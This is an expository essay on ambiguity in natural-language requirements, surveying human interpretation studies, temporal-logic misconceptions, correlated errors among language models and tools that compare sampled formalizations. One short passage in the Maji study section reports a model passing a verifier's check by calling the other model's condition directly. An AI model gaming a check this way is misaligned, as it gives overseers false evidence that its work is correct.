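Some sentences can be parsed in so many ways that readers are unlikely to choose the same reading. *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997) describes one from the requirements for the International Space Station. It uses a long mixture of "ands" and "ors" to specify when a computer should switch all the devices on a data bus to their backups. The phrase "within 100 millisec" could apply to any of several parts of the sentence.

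Four people, two of them domain experts, separately turned the sentence into a table of conditions. All four had used such tables before, but they produced four different tables, which varied in how many conditions they listed and in which combinations should trigger the switch. Easterbrook and Callahan combined these into a version they thought captured the intended meaning, and it differed from all four. If that version was right, all four people had misread the sentence, but comparing any two of their tables would have revealed a problem.

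Easterbrook and Callahan call this sentence an extreme example, but readers also disagree about more ordinary requirements. In *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (2010), de Bruijn and Dekkers had three experienced professionals separately interpret 102 requirements from a Dutch software project, then meet to compare results.

| Interpretations among the three reviewers | Requirements | Chance that two of the reviewers, picked at random, agree |
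|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 100% |
| Two | 41 | 33% |
| Three | 25 | 0% |

On average, two reviewers agreed on 49% of the requirements, and all three agreed on 35%. Reviewers disagreed more about longer requirements. Requirements with one interpretation averaged 11 words and those with two averaged 20, though de Bruijn and Dekkers note that the longer ones may also have expressed more complicated ideas.

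Readers can agree about a requirement in conversation and miss differences that would appear if they each wrote it as a formula. The reviewers agreed on a requirement for an overview of old and new values with "difference percentages". If a value rises from 80 to 100, the difference is 25% of the old value but 20% of the new one, and the requirement doesn't specify which to use. Two formalizers would have to choose, and they might choose differently. Conversely, the reviewers were convinced that their readings of a requirement about changing start and end dates differed, but de Bruijn and Dekkers doubted that the reviewers would have built different systems.

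Words about time are another source of different formulas. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, in *Language and communication problems in formalization*, used a tool called QuARS to search for risky words in a description of a steam boiler, which formal-methods researchers had written as a shared test problem. After checking the tool's results by hand, they counted 16 real defects, nine of them about time. One sentence tells the program to change mode "as soon as" someone has repaired a measuring unit. This can mean either of the following:

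```
at the next step:   always (repaired implies the mode changes at the next step)
at some later time: always (repaired implies the mode eventually changes)
```

The first formula entails the second, but not vice versa. The first forbids the program from waiting an hour before it changes mode and the second allows it, so an equivalence check can return this behaviour as a distinguishing case. Fantechi and colleagues identify the possible readings but don't measure how many people choose each.

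Words with two unrelated senses, such as "bank", are seldom a problem because context usually rules one out. Kamsties, Berry and Paech consider words with several related senses more troublesome. In their example of a nuclear plant safety system, an operator can press a button to block a safety signal, but a "manual block" is permitted only while the pressure is below a threshold. The phrase can mean either pressing the button or the blocked state that follows. If the pressure rises to the threshold after the operator presses the button, the block stays in force on the first reading but must end on the second. Formalizers who choose different senses will write formalizations that differ in at least one case, but Kamsties and colleagues do not report how often readers interpret such words differently.

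### "When" and "only when"

The word "when" in the relief valve sentence doesn't settle whether the pressure condition is merely sufficient for opening the valve or also necessary.

In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), Jannik Fischbach and colleagues asked 104 people who work with requirements how they understood 12 conditional sentences. The respondents disagreed about whether the condition was only sufficient or also necessary, even when they knew how the system behaved. This disagreement is more encouraging than the valve example, in which both formalizers leave out "only then". If half of all formalizers added it, two chosen at random would differ half the time.

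But formalizers may be more uniform than the people in that survey. Logic courses usually teach students to translate "if" as a one-way implication, and a formalizer may treat "when" the same way. Training could therefore lead formalizers to share a misreading where other readers would disagree. They could also share the opposite error. If an alarm must sound when a door opens, and two formalizers both add "only then", their formulas forbid the alarm from sounding for a fire.

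### What the writer leaves out

Gause and Weinberg trace ambiguity to poor expression and missing information. Their example of missing information is a request to protect a small group of people from a hostile environment, which an igloo, a Bavarian castle or a space station would satisfy. Designers would probably give different answers, but formalizers could all leave the missing details open, as they did with the relief valve.

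Sometimes a reader supplies a missing fact without noticing. Kamsties, Berry and Paech mention the requirement "Generate a dial tone", which is clear within one country but ambiguous in an international telephone system because national standards conflict. Two engineers from the same country are likely to write the same formula, which will be wrong for some other country.

A sentence may also leave unclear whether it states a fact or a requirement. Another of their examples is that lift doors never open at a floor unless the lift is stationary there. This could describe a mechanical lock or something the software must ensure. A formalizer who reads it as a fact will add it to the domain assumptions and not to the formula. If everyone does this, the formalizations agree, and nobody proves that the software keeps the doors shut.

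Comparing formalizations would probably not have revealed one omission in the space station requirements. The designers' original model ran its failure checks in a fixed order, which the requirements never stated. Easterbrook and Callahan combined six paragraphs of the requirements into one table, used a tool to test whether the conditions for two different recovery actions could hold at once, and found that they could for every pair. The independent checking team had already suspected the problem, but the tool provided concrete counterexamples. It needed only one formalization because it tested the conditions against each other.

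Some omissions are easier to notice. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues studied teams of students who modelled a Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, from the same requirements document. The teams used different specification languages, and each spent at least 100 hours. The document had 57 known defects: 38 ambiguities, 13 omissions and 6 conflicts. When a team reported a problem, the document's author answered only that team, so the answers could not become a common cause as they could in the NASA experiment.

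The teams reported ambiguities less often than other defects, relative to how many the document contained. They often resolved an ambiguity unconsciously, and misinterpreted ambiguities more often than other defects. One likely reason is that anyone using a modelling language must decide what happens in each situation, which makes a missing response easier to notice, while someone who has already picked one meaning of an ambiguous sentence has no reason to ask about it.

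This does not show that omissions are generally safer than ambiguities. Kamsties and colleagues included only omissions that a reader could detect without knowing the application, which excludes the kind in the valve sentence. They also compiled their list of defects from their own review and the students' questions, so it would not include an ambiguity that they and all the students resolved the same way. Similarly, the PODS count could not include a misreading shared by all three teams.

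### Errors in the logic

A formalizer can understand a sentence correctly and still write the wrong formula. Suppose the requirement is "At every moment, if the pressure is high, the valve is open." A formalizer might write "high implies open" and assume this covers every moment. In linear temporal logic, a formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first step of a trace, so the formula would still be true if the valve stayed shut at high pressure from the second step onwards.

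In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Ben Greenman, Sam Saarinen and colleagues studied such mistakes over two years through three written surveys and one round of think-aloud interviews. Students and researchers translated English into temporal logic, translated formulas into English, and judged whether traces satisfied a formula. The last task separates misunderstandings of the logic from misunderstandings of the English. Several misconceptions recurred, including the assumption that an unwritten "always" applies to the whole formula. Translating English into logic, which is what formalizers do, produced the most errors.

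A second study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), by Greenman and others, found mistakes even among experts. The questions in both studies had known answers, so the researchers could detect an error even if every participant made it. If two formalizers both leave out "always", they write the same formula, so an equivalence check would not detect the error, and clearer English would not prevent it.

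Written instructions can teach a misconception to a whole group. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, examined the guidelines that people followed when they checked 1,000 reference formulas for MALLS, a dataset of English sentences translated into first-order logic. If a sentence had no explicit word such as "every" or "some", the guidelines allowed either "for all" or "there exists". They also treated "and", "implies" and "if and only if" as sometimes interchangeable. For the sentence "A turtle has a shell and can swim", they accepted a formula that means

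```
there is something such that, if it is a turtle, it has a shell and can swim
```

This formula is true as long as something that is not a turtle exists, such as a teapot, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false. It would be true even if no turtle could swim. Brunello and colleagues found resulting errors in the reference formulas. For example, the formula for a sentence about what birds and fish can do states only that some of them can do it. Checkers who follow the same guidelines can approve the same wrong formula even if they work independently.

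### Laws, protocols and scientific claims

In several other experiments, people separately encoded the same text. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. Each program received the same record of a car's speed on an hour-long commute. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The experiment is much like an ambiguity poll in which the answer is the number of tickets.

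Speed and speed limit are both plain numbers, so the programmers disagreed about matters that the law leaves open, such as whether several minutes of speeding count as one offence or hundreds. One group received a more detailed specification that lawyers had reviewed, and its results still varied, but less. Nobody had established the correct number of tickets, so the experiment could not show whether programs that agreed were right.

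People with legal training can still interpret the same text differently. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code*, Alice Witt, Anna Huggins and colleagues (2021) had legally trained people encode parts of Australian copyright law. Their encodings became much more similar when they first agreed on the key legal terms to use as the basic units of their rules, but they still made different choices about interpretation and level of detail.

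Agreed terms carry the same risk as a shared list of variables, because an unsuitable term can put the same mistake into every encoding. Witt and colleagues distinguish checking that the code is technically sound from checking that it matches the law.

Jane Yen and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation*, examined 39 students' implementations of the Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP), which computers use to report network errors and test connections. The standard "ping" program provided an outside test of correctness, and 24 of the implementations worked with it. One difficulty was the checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged messages. The ICMP standard specifies where the checksum calculation starts but not where it ends, and the students interpreted the range in seven different ways. This omission led to different readings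 because every program needs an end point to calculate a checksum, and the students had to choose one themselves. The ping test could also have caught an error that every student made, but only in the functions it used.

*Expressing High-Level Scientific Claims with Formal Semantics* (Bucur et al., 2021) came closer to independent formalization. Its four authors, all experts in formal knowledge representation, separately translated 25 claims from scientific articles using a template. In one translation, for example, obesity with metabolic abnormality "frequently" occurs together with knee osteoarthritis. "Frequently" means in at least 10% of cases, "mostly" at least 50% and "generally" at least 90%, so the experts had to choose a threshold even if the article gave none.

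Each expert then reviewed all four versions of every claim without knowing who had written them. At least one expert marked a mistake in 38 of the 100 formalizations. After the experts discussed the claims, that number fell to 6. The number of claims for which all four experts agreed on a best version rose from 2 to 21.

The formalizations had not changed, so the experts must have withdrawn most of their objections. Those objections may have been wrong, or colleagues may have talked the experts out of some that were right. Bucur and colleagues acknowledge that social pressure may have affected the discussion, and nobody outside the group judged the results. The four experts had also studied the same 50 worked examples and started from claims that had already been selected and reworded, so an error in the rewording would have affected all four versions.

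The experiments differ in what they could detect.

| Study | What people wrote | What the researchers compared it with | Could it reveal an error that everyone made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook and Callahan | Tables for one requirement | The other tables and an agreed version | Only if the discussion exposed it |
| de Bruijn and Dekkers | Interpretations in words | The other interpretations | No |
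| Kamsties and colleagues (Tamagotchi) | Models of a toy | The customer's intended meaning | Yes, for defects on the list |
| Greenman and colleagues | Temporal logic formulas | Known answers | Yes |
| Shay and colleagues | Programs that issue speeding tickets | The other programs | No |
| Witt and colleagues | Encoded copyright law | The other encodings | No |
| Yen and colleagues | Network programs | The standard ping program | Yes, for the functions tested |
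| Bucur and colleagues | Formal scientific claims | The four experts' own judgements | Only if one of them noticed |

### Why ambiguity causes few recorded faults

De Bruijn and Dekkers tested whether ambiguity that makes readers disagree this often also causes many faults in finished software. They studied the project that supplied their 102 requirements. The project took about 21 person-years and was cancelled after testers found more than 100 blocking issues. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of these issues.

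De Bruijn and Dekkers analysed 40 of the 109 most serious issues, including all five that looked likely to come from ambiguity. They traced only one to ambiguity, in a requirement that batch processing finish within a "reasonable time frame". Philippo, Heijstek and colleagues, including Daniel Berry, who had co-written the handbook on ambiguity, came to a similar conclusion in *Requirement Ambiguity Not as Important as Expected* (2013).

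Readers agree partly because they talk to each other. The contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear and spent 180 hours on workshops to clarify it. Ribeiro (2016) accepts that inspections and discussions seem to resolve much ambiguity, but argues that they may miss the types that readers resolve unconsciously. Readers don't ask about a second meaning they haven't noticed. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that ambiguity does more harm in a document people believe is good, because they question it less.

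Their fault count also leaves out shared misreadings. They attributed an issue to ambiguity only if the software satisfied one valid reading of a requirement and the testers rejected it because they had another, so a misreading shared by developers and testers could not count. The low total therefore shows that few differing readings survived into the finished software, but it provides little information about shared misreadings.

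Omissions are more common in the same data. De Bruijn and Dekkers found no requirement behind six of the 40 issues. They also looked more closely at 13 of the 27 other issues that the contractor had accepted as its own mistakes, and found no requirement behind nine. At least 15 of the 40 issues therefore concerned behaviour that the document did not require, although some were objections to design choices the customer had left to the contractor.

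De Bruijn and Dekkers also rewrote five ambiguous requirements to see whether clearer wording would reduce disagreement. The reviewers then agreed on what four of the five meant. The fifth still contained a vague word, and making it precise would have restricted the design more than the customer wanted. Nobody checked whether the new wording of the other four expressed what the customer had meant.

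## How often language models make the same mistake

A team can get a second formalization within minutes, without a second person, by running a language model again or giving the same requirement to another company's model. How much the second formula adds depends on how often it contains the same error as the first.

Language models share some causes of error that separate people don't share, or share to a lesser degree. Companies train them on much of the same public text, so a mistake common in that text can appear in all of them. Some pairs of models are closely related because one company made both or one started as a copy of the other. The models usually receive the same prompt, including any misleading variable list. They may also respond in the same way when the requirement leaves something out, such as by assuming the most common case. Two runs of one model share all of these causes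 and differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random.

### Twelve models and 224 programming problems

The most detailed measurements concern programs rather than formulas. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model wrote five programs per problem for each combination of five languages and three prompts: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The researchers excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then analyzed shared failures among the remaining programs that failed at least one later test.

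Suppose a problem has T tests, and two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of them. If each program's failures fell on random tests, we could calculate how many failures they would have in common, and compare this with the actual number:

```
expected overlap:  E = F₁ × F₂ / T
overlap statistic: Z = (tests that both fail − E) / standard deviation of the overlap
```

If two programs each fail three of ten tests, the number of shared failures expected by chance (E) is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they share one failure, Z, the number of standard deviations above E, is about 0.1, which is close to independence. If they fail the same three tests, Z is 3.

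On ordinary tests, Z averaged 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average was 3.39 and the proportion was 71.8%. The two averages are not directly comparable because Z can go higher when there are more tests. Each problem has roughly ten ordinary tests and 21 edge cases, and two programs that fail exactly the same tests have a Z of 3 with ten tests and about 4.5 with 21. The percentages are easier to compare, although more tests also make a given degree of overlap easier to detect.

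The statistic treats all tests as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make programs fail together, so a high Z doesn't prove that two models had the same wrong idea. To find out whether models did, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, many programs used a slow method and failed the same tests with large inputs. A formalizer has little opportunity to make that mistake, because a formula states what the result must be, not how to compute it.

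Another problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was that they used totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored the layout. If two formalizers shared this misconception but applied it differently, they would produce different misreadings, and an equivalence check would report the difference.

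### What voting gained

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much a majority vote improves on a single program. They compare the actual gain with the gain that independent failures would allow, and call the result *redundancy effectiveness*:

```
                 reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members
effectiveness = ----------------------------------------------------------------------
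                 reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members
```

A vote among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, less than half the gain that independent failures would have produced (an effectiveness of 0.43). A vote among five programs reached 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44.

| What varied among the three programs | Effectiveness if all the same | Effectiveness if at least two differed |
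|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the prompt hardly helped, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. But all three prompts contained the same problem statement, so this result doesn't show what effect rewording the requirement itself would have.

No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone. A weaker model can still be useful for comparison if its answers differ from the better model's where the better model is wrong.

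Nogueira and colleagues chose these contest problems because their text is precise and allows only one correct behaviour. Like the launch interceptor experiments, the study therefore mostly measures shared difficulty and provides little evidence about ambiguous wording. The researchers call contest problems a best case for independence, and argue that diversity missing from these problems is unlikely to appear in messier real tasks. Their argument seems doubtful for ambiguous requirements, which can also lead models to different readings.

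### Whether stronger models err more alike

Two earlier studies used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models gave the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even after accounting for the company that made them and similar factors.

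These percentages correspond to the assumption, in the earlier calculation for two formalizers, that wrong readings match half the time. They don't measure how often both models are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overall agreement and corrected it for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, is

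```
(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracy. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, the measure is about 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their final answers.

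Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite: the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

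| Study | Task | What counts as similar | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple choice | The same wrong answer when both are wrong | More alike |
| Goel and colleagues | Multiple choice | Agreement beyond what accuracy explains | More alike |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Programs | Failing the same tests more than chance predicts | Less alike |

Part of the conflict may come from which models each study compared. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar strength, while Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker. A strong model could well make different mistakes from weak models but much the same mistakes as other strong models.

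*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports this pattern when models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller one that anyone can download. In the programming study, too, pairs of strong models had only moderate redundancy effectiveness.

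The tasks differ as well. A multiple-choice question may contain one especially tempting wrong option that even good models choose. If the official answer is wrong, all the models that answer correctly will appear to make the same error. Nogueira and colleagues also left out the largest models, partly because of cost. So the conflict is not fully resolved, but a team would probably choose two strong models as formalizers, and the comparisons between similarly strong models are less encouraging.

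Results from three recent leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, show how little such a team might gain. Each judged 91–93% of the pairs correctly, but Hossain and colleagues found that they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If each model is wrong on 8% of pairs, two of them would both be wrong on about 5% of pairs instead of 0.6%. When one is wrong, the other would be wrong too about 60% of the time.

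The correlation among the three judges was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert a correlation ρ among *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). These three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. They warn that this number measures lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a vote. Judges who choose between two responses also have only one way to be wrong, while formalizers have many.

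### Another run or another company

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found an error correlation of 0.80 between runs of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Repeated runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for independent formalizers. Using different models is better, though their errors are still far from independent.

Whether the models come from different companies matters much less. In Chen's data, the correlation was 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on another. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised the rate of matching errors by only two to seven percentage points. One of their pairs, from Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between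 the two models. The group of coding agents that failed together in Ron and colleagues' experiment also spanned several agent systems.

Sometimes every model fails on the same problem, and correlations between pairs of models don't show how often this happens. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. On programming, all 18 models tested failed the same 5 of 63 problems. These problems resemble sentences that every formalizer misreads, for which adding more formalizers doesn't help.

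On 79 science questions, the models were all wrong on 10 when they had to write their own answers, but on none when they could choose from a list of options. Writing a formula is more like writing an answer than choosing one. These rates are only upper limits on how often the models made the same mistake, because their wrong answers may differ.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics questions. Two of the six turned out not to be genuine shared errors. The other four came from a shared convention or assumption, such as reporting an enthalpy (a measure of heat content) per mole. A formalizer can make the same kind of error by assuming a customary unit that the requirement's writer did not intend.

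### Gaps that every run fills in the same way

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that training penalizes hedging, which pushes models towards a single confident interpretation. If so, repeated runs could agree even when the text is unclear.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with 378 short programming tasks. They used ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of each task and ran three models ten times each on every version. One task, unclear even in its original form, was to find the maximum value in a list of integers, other numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest integer.

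On the original tasks, 10–11% led all ten runs to the same wrong behaviour. On the unclear versions, the rate was between 23% and 55%, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. The results for GPT-4.1-mini allow a comparison between the kinds of flaw:

| Flaw in the text | All ten runs agree | All ten agree and are wrong | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 50% | 23% | 46% |
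| Incomplete | 56% | 32% | 58% |
| Contradictory | 57% | 50% | 87% |

Incomplete text led to more shared errors than ambiguous text, as the relief valve example suggests. The exact rates may not apply to real requirements, because someone introduced the flaws on purpose and may have removed facts that no reader could have guessed. Still, even when ten runs agreed, they were wrong about half the time on ambiguous or incomplete text. This is a problem for tools that compare sampled formalizations and treat agreement as a sign that the requirement is clear.

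Adding more runs reduces shared errors only a little. On the original tasks, going from 10 runs to 25 lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 11.1% to 8.5%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that a team would need about 300 identical results to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of further runs would differ, and even then the team would know only that the model is consistent.

Ambiguity often makes models disagree. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, wrote 5,216 ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks and found that models frequently produced programs that behaved differently. For instance, if a task says to return a list "filtered by" a threshold, one program keeps the items above it and another keeps the rest. The two studies are compatible, because Richter and Papadakis also found that disagreement was on average 2.8 times as high on unclear text, although runs don't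 disagree on every unclear task.

### A gap that misled people more than some models

People and models aren't always misled by the same gaps in a requirement. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of old human-written programs with programs from 14 models. One contest problem asks for the maximum of a quantity over the numbers between two integers, *i* and *j*. In the 5,000 tests, *i* runs from 1 to 100 and *j* from 1 to 50.

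About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the tests, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. There are exactly 3,725 pairs in which *i* is larger than *j*, so the mistake was probably to assume that the first number is the smaller one. If that was the only fault, two human programs picked at random would both have it about 18% of the time, and a human program and one from a commercial model would both have it about 1% of the time.

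The commercial models may have done well because solutions to this old problem were in their training data. The smaller downloadable models failed in much the same places as people. In most comparisons, though, Almeida and colleagues found fewer joint failures when they paired a human program with a model's program than when they paired two programs from the same source.

### Requirements and temporal logic

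No study seems to have directly measured how often separate language models write the same wrong formula for one requirement. Such a study would need requirements whose intended meaning is known, formalizations from several models, and a record of which wrong meaning each incorrect formalization has. Each existing study lacks at least one of these.

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) uses the most closely related material. A model translated the criteria from 96 clinical trial documents into Dafny conditions, and either the same model or a different one wrote a program from the same criteria. The verifier then checked the program against the conditions. When the same model did both jobs, the results agreed only 59.3% of the time. With different models, agreement ranged from 14.3% to 53.0%. Models clearly do interpret real requirements differently, even when the same model writes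 both formalizations. These rates don't measure how many of the agreed results were wrong.

In one setup, some of the agreement wasn't real because the weaker model passed the check by having its program call the other model's condition directly. Removing these cases reduced agreement from 14.3% to 13.2%. A team should therefore make sure that neither formalizer can see or reuse the other's work.

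*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the errors in machine-written formulas. The most common, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. Both kinds of error make a formula too permissive, as in the relief valve example, but the totals don't show whether different models made them on the same requirement.

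Models probably do make the same mistake when a requirement leaves out timing. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that models tend to write "eventually" when an aerospace requirement doesn't state when something must happen. Suppose an engineer writes that an aircraft must adjust its heading after a deviation, meaning immediately. Two models that both write "eventually" would produce equivalent formulas, and both formulas would allow the aircraft to wait an hour.

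## Comparing many machine-written formalizations of one requirement

Once a team has set up a language model to formalize requirements, ten formalizations of a sentence take little more effort than one. Several tools now use this to collect repeated formalizations of the same sentence from one or more models. They group the formulas by meaning and use the group sizes to decide whether to accept a formula, ask the user or give up.

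The groups can be used to find ambiguity or to certify correctness. To find ambiguity, the tool checks whether the formulas differ in meaning and, if they do, asks someone what the requirement was intended to mean. To certify correctness, it accepts the meaning shared by all or most of the formulas. Finding ambiguity requires no assumption about how errors are distributed, because two formulas with different meanings cannot both be right. Certifying correctness works only if models seldom repeat the same mistake, but repeated runs of one model tend to be wrong together, with an error correlation of 0.80 in Chen's results.

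### Groups and semantic entropy

A tool puts the first formula in its own group. It then uses an equivalence check to compare each later formula with one member of every existing group, and adds the formula to the group that matches. If none matches, the formula starts a new group. One comparison per group is enough, because a formula equivalent to one member is equivalent to all of them. Ten formulas with the same meaning take nine comparisons, and ten with different meanings take 45. If the tool counts a solver timeout as a difference, it may put equivalent formulas in separate groups and overstate the model's uncertainty.

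*Semantic entropy* summarizes the result in one number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023 to detect when language models make up answers. If the groups contain proportions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on of the samples, then

```
H = −(p1 ln p1 + p2 ln p2 + …)
```

Suppose a model formalizes the relief valve sentence ten times. Seven samples write reading A (5 seconds in a row), two write reading B (5 seconds in total), and one writes reading A with "only then" added. The entropy is

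```
H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1)
  = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23
  = 0.80
```

Kiro compares the entropy with two adjustable thresholds. It accepts a formula from the largest group if the entropy is below the lower threshold, and asks the user if the entropy is between the two. If the entropy is above the upper threshold, it accepts no formula, on the grounds that the model is probably hallucinating and the requirement needs rewording. The last column of the table shows the outcome for illustrative thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5.

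| How ten samples split | Entropy H | Share of the largest group | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | Accept |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 90% | Accept |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 50% | Ask |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 70% | Ask |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | 40% | Ask |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 10% | Abstain |

Entropy and the size of the largest group can rank splits differently. An even split between two meanings has lower entropy than the 7, 2, 1 split. With a lower threshold of 0.75, the tool would accept one of two equally common meanings without asking, but would ask about a meaning that 70% of the samples share.

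H depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the intended meaning has no effect on it. Ten copies of reading A give H = 0, and so do ten copies of the correct formula. A unanimous result is unlikely to come from a misreading the model makes only occasionally, but it can easily come from a habitual one. If a model writes a certain wrong meaning half the time, ten samples will all have that meaning only about once in a thousand tries. If it writes the wrong meaning 95% of the time, they will all have it in 60% of tries.

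### Turning a disagreement into a question

Kiro bases its question on the two largest groups. It finds the situations where their formulas differ and translates the difference back into English. In one example, a property-management platform is required to "remove the record" when an owner confirms a deletion. This could mean erasing the record, or hiding it from users while keeping it for audits. The user can keep the requirement as written, which gives it the first meaning, or change it to express the second.

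Disagreement serves only to reveal ambiguity, and someone who knows the intended meaning answers the question. But a question about two groups leaves out any other groups. In the valve example, the engineer would again choose between readings A and B, and the question would not include the correct formula, which is in a group by itself.

A single sample that differs from the rest can be the most useful one for finding ambiguity. If a model adds "only then" in one run out of ten on average, ten runs can easily miss it, but thirty runs have a 96% chance of including it at least once. A majority vote would almost always discard such a formula, and an entropy threshold can discard it too. If nine samples use reading A and one adds "only then", the entropy is 0.33, so a tool with a lower threshold of 0.5 accepts reading A without showing anyone the difference.

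A tool can instead ask the user about every group. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ARTEMIS, which shows the user short behaviours and asks whether the system may behave that way. An earlier tool, LTLTalk, chose each behaviour to separate a pair of candidates, so it could need 15 questions to choose among 16 meanings. ARTEMIS looks for behaviours that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so each answer removes about half of them and 16 meanings take about four questions.

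ARTEMIS also breaks a requirement into parts, so that each behaviour involves fewer variables. One aircraft requirement calls for a response when sensor readings exceed their limits. One candidate triggers the response only when the readings first exceed the limits, and another triggers it at every moment they do. The user can settle this part without considering the rest of the sentence. For requirements with more than ten candidates, Mendoza and colleagues report that ARTEMIS reduced the user's checking effort by a factor of 2.5 on average compared with earlier tools.

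With this method, the engineer would eventually see a valve that opens at 2 bar, because one sample forbids it and nine allow it. Rejecting that behaviour would eliminate all nine. But if no sample had contained "only then", the samples would not have disagreed about 2 bar, so the tool would have had no basis for asking about it, however well it chose its questions.

Differences between formalizations can also come from model errors, so some questions will not concern an ambiguity in the text. Mendoza and colleagues call a requirement ambiguous if experts would find several different formalizations plausible, and a formalization erroneous if no expert would find it plausible.

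### Choices made before the samples differ

Kiro can introduce an error before it draws any samples. A language model first rewrites vague requirements as testable ones, and all the formalizations start from the rewritten text. In the deletion example, the model replaces "remove the record" with an instruction to hide the record but keep it, because another requirement is to have an audit trail. This seems sensible, but if it were wrong, every sample would formalize the wrong sentence, and the entropy could still be zero.

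The model also supplies background facts, such as that durations are never negative. Kiro samples these facts several times and keeps those that appear often enough, so a false assumption that the model makes consistently would pass the filter. If that assumption also ruled out the situations in which two formulas differ, as the sealed-vessel assumption did for the two valve readings, Kiro would put both formulas in one group.

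Users can let a language model answer Kiro's questions for them. This saves time, but then the person who knows what the requirement was meant to say never sees the disagreement.

### How often the largest group is right

An early test of choosing the largest group used mathematics. One problem in Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, asks for the product of 6 and the repeating decimal 0.666… Of four formalizations by GPT-4, two wrote the decimal correctly as 2/3, one as 0.66 and one as 0.6666. The two correct versions are equivalent once the tool has matched their variable names. Voting works well in cases like this, where the wrong versions differ from each other, so each forms its own group and the correct group is the largest.

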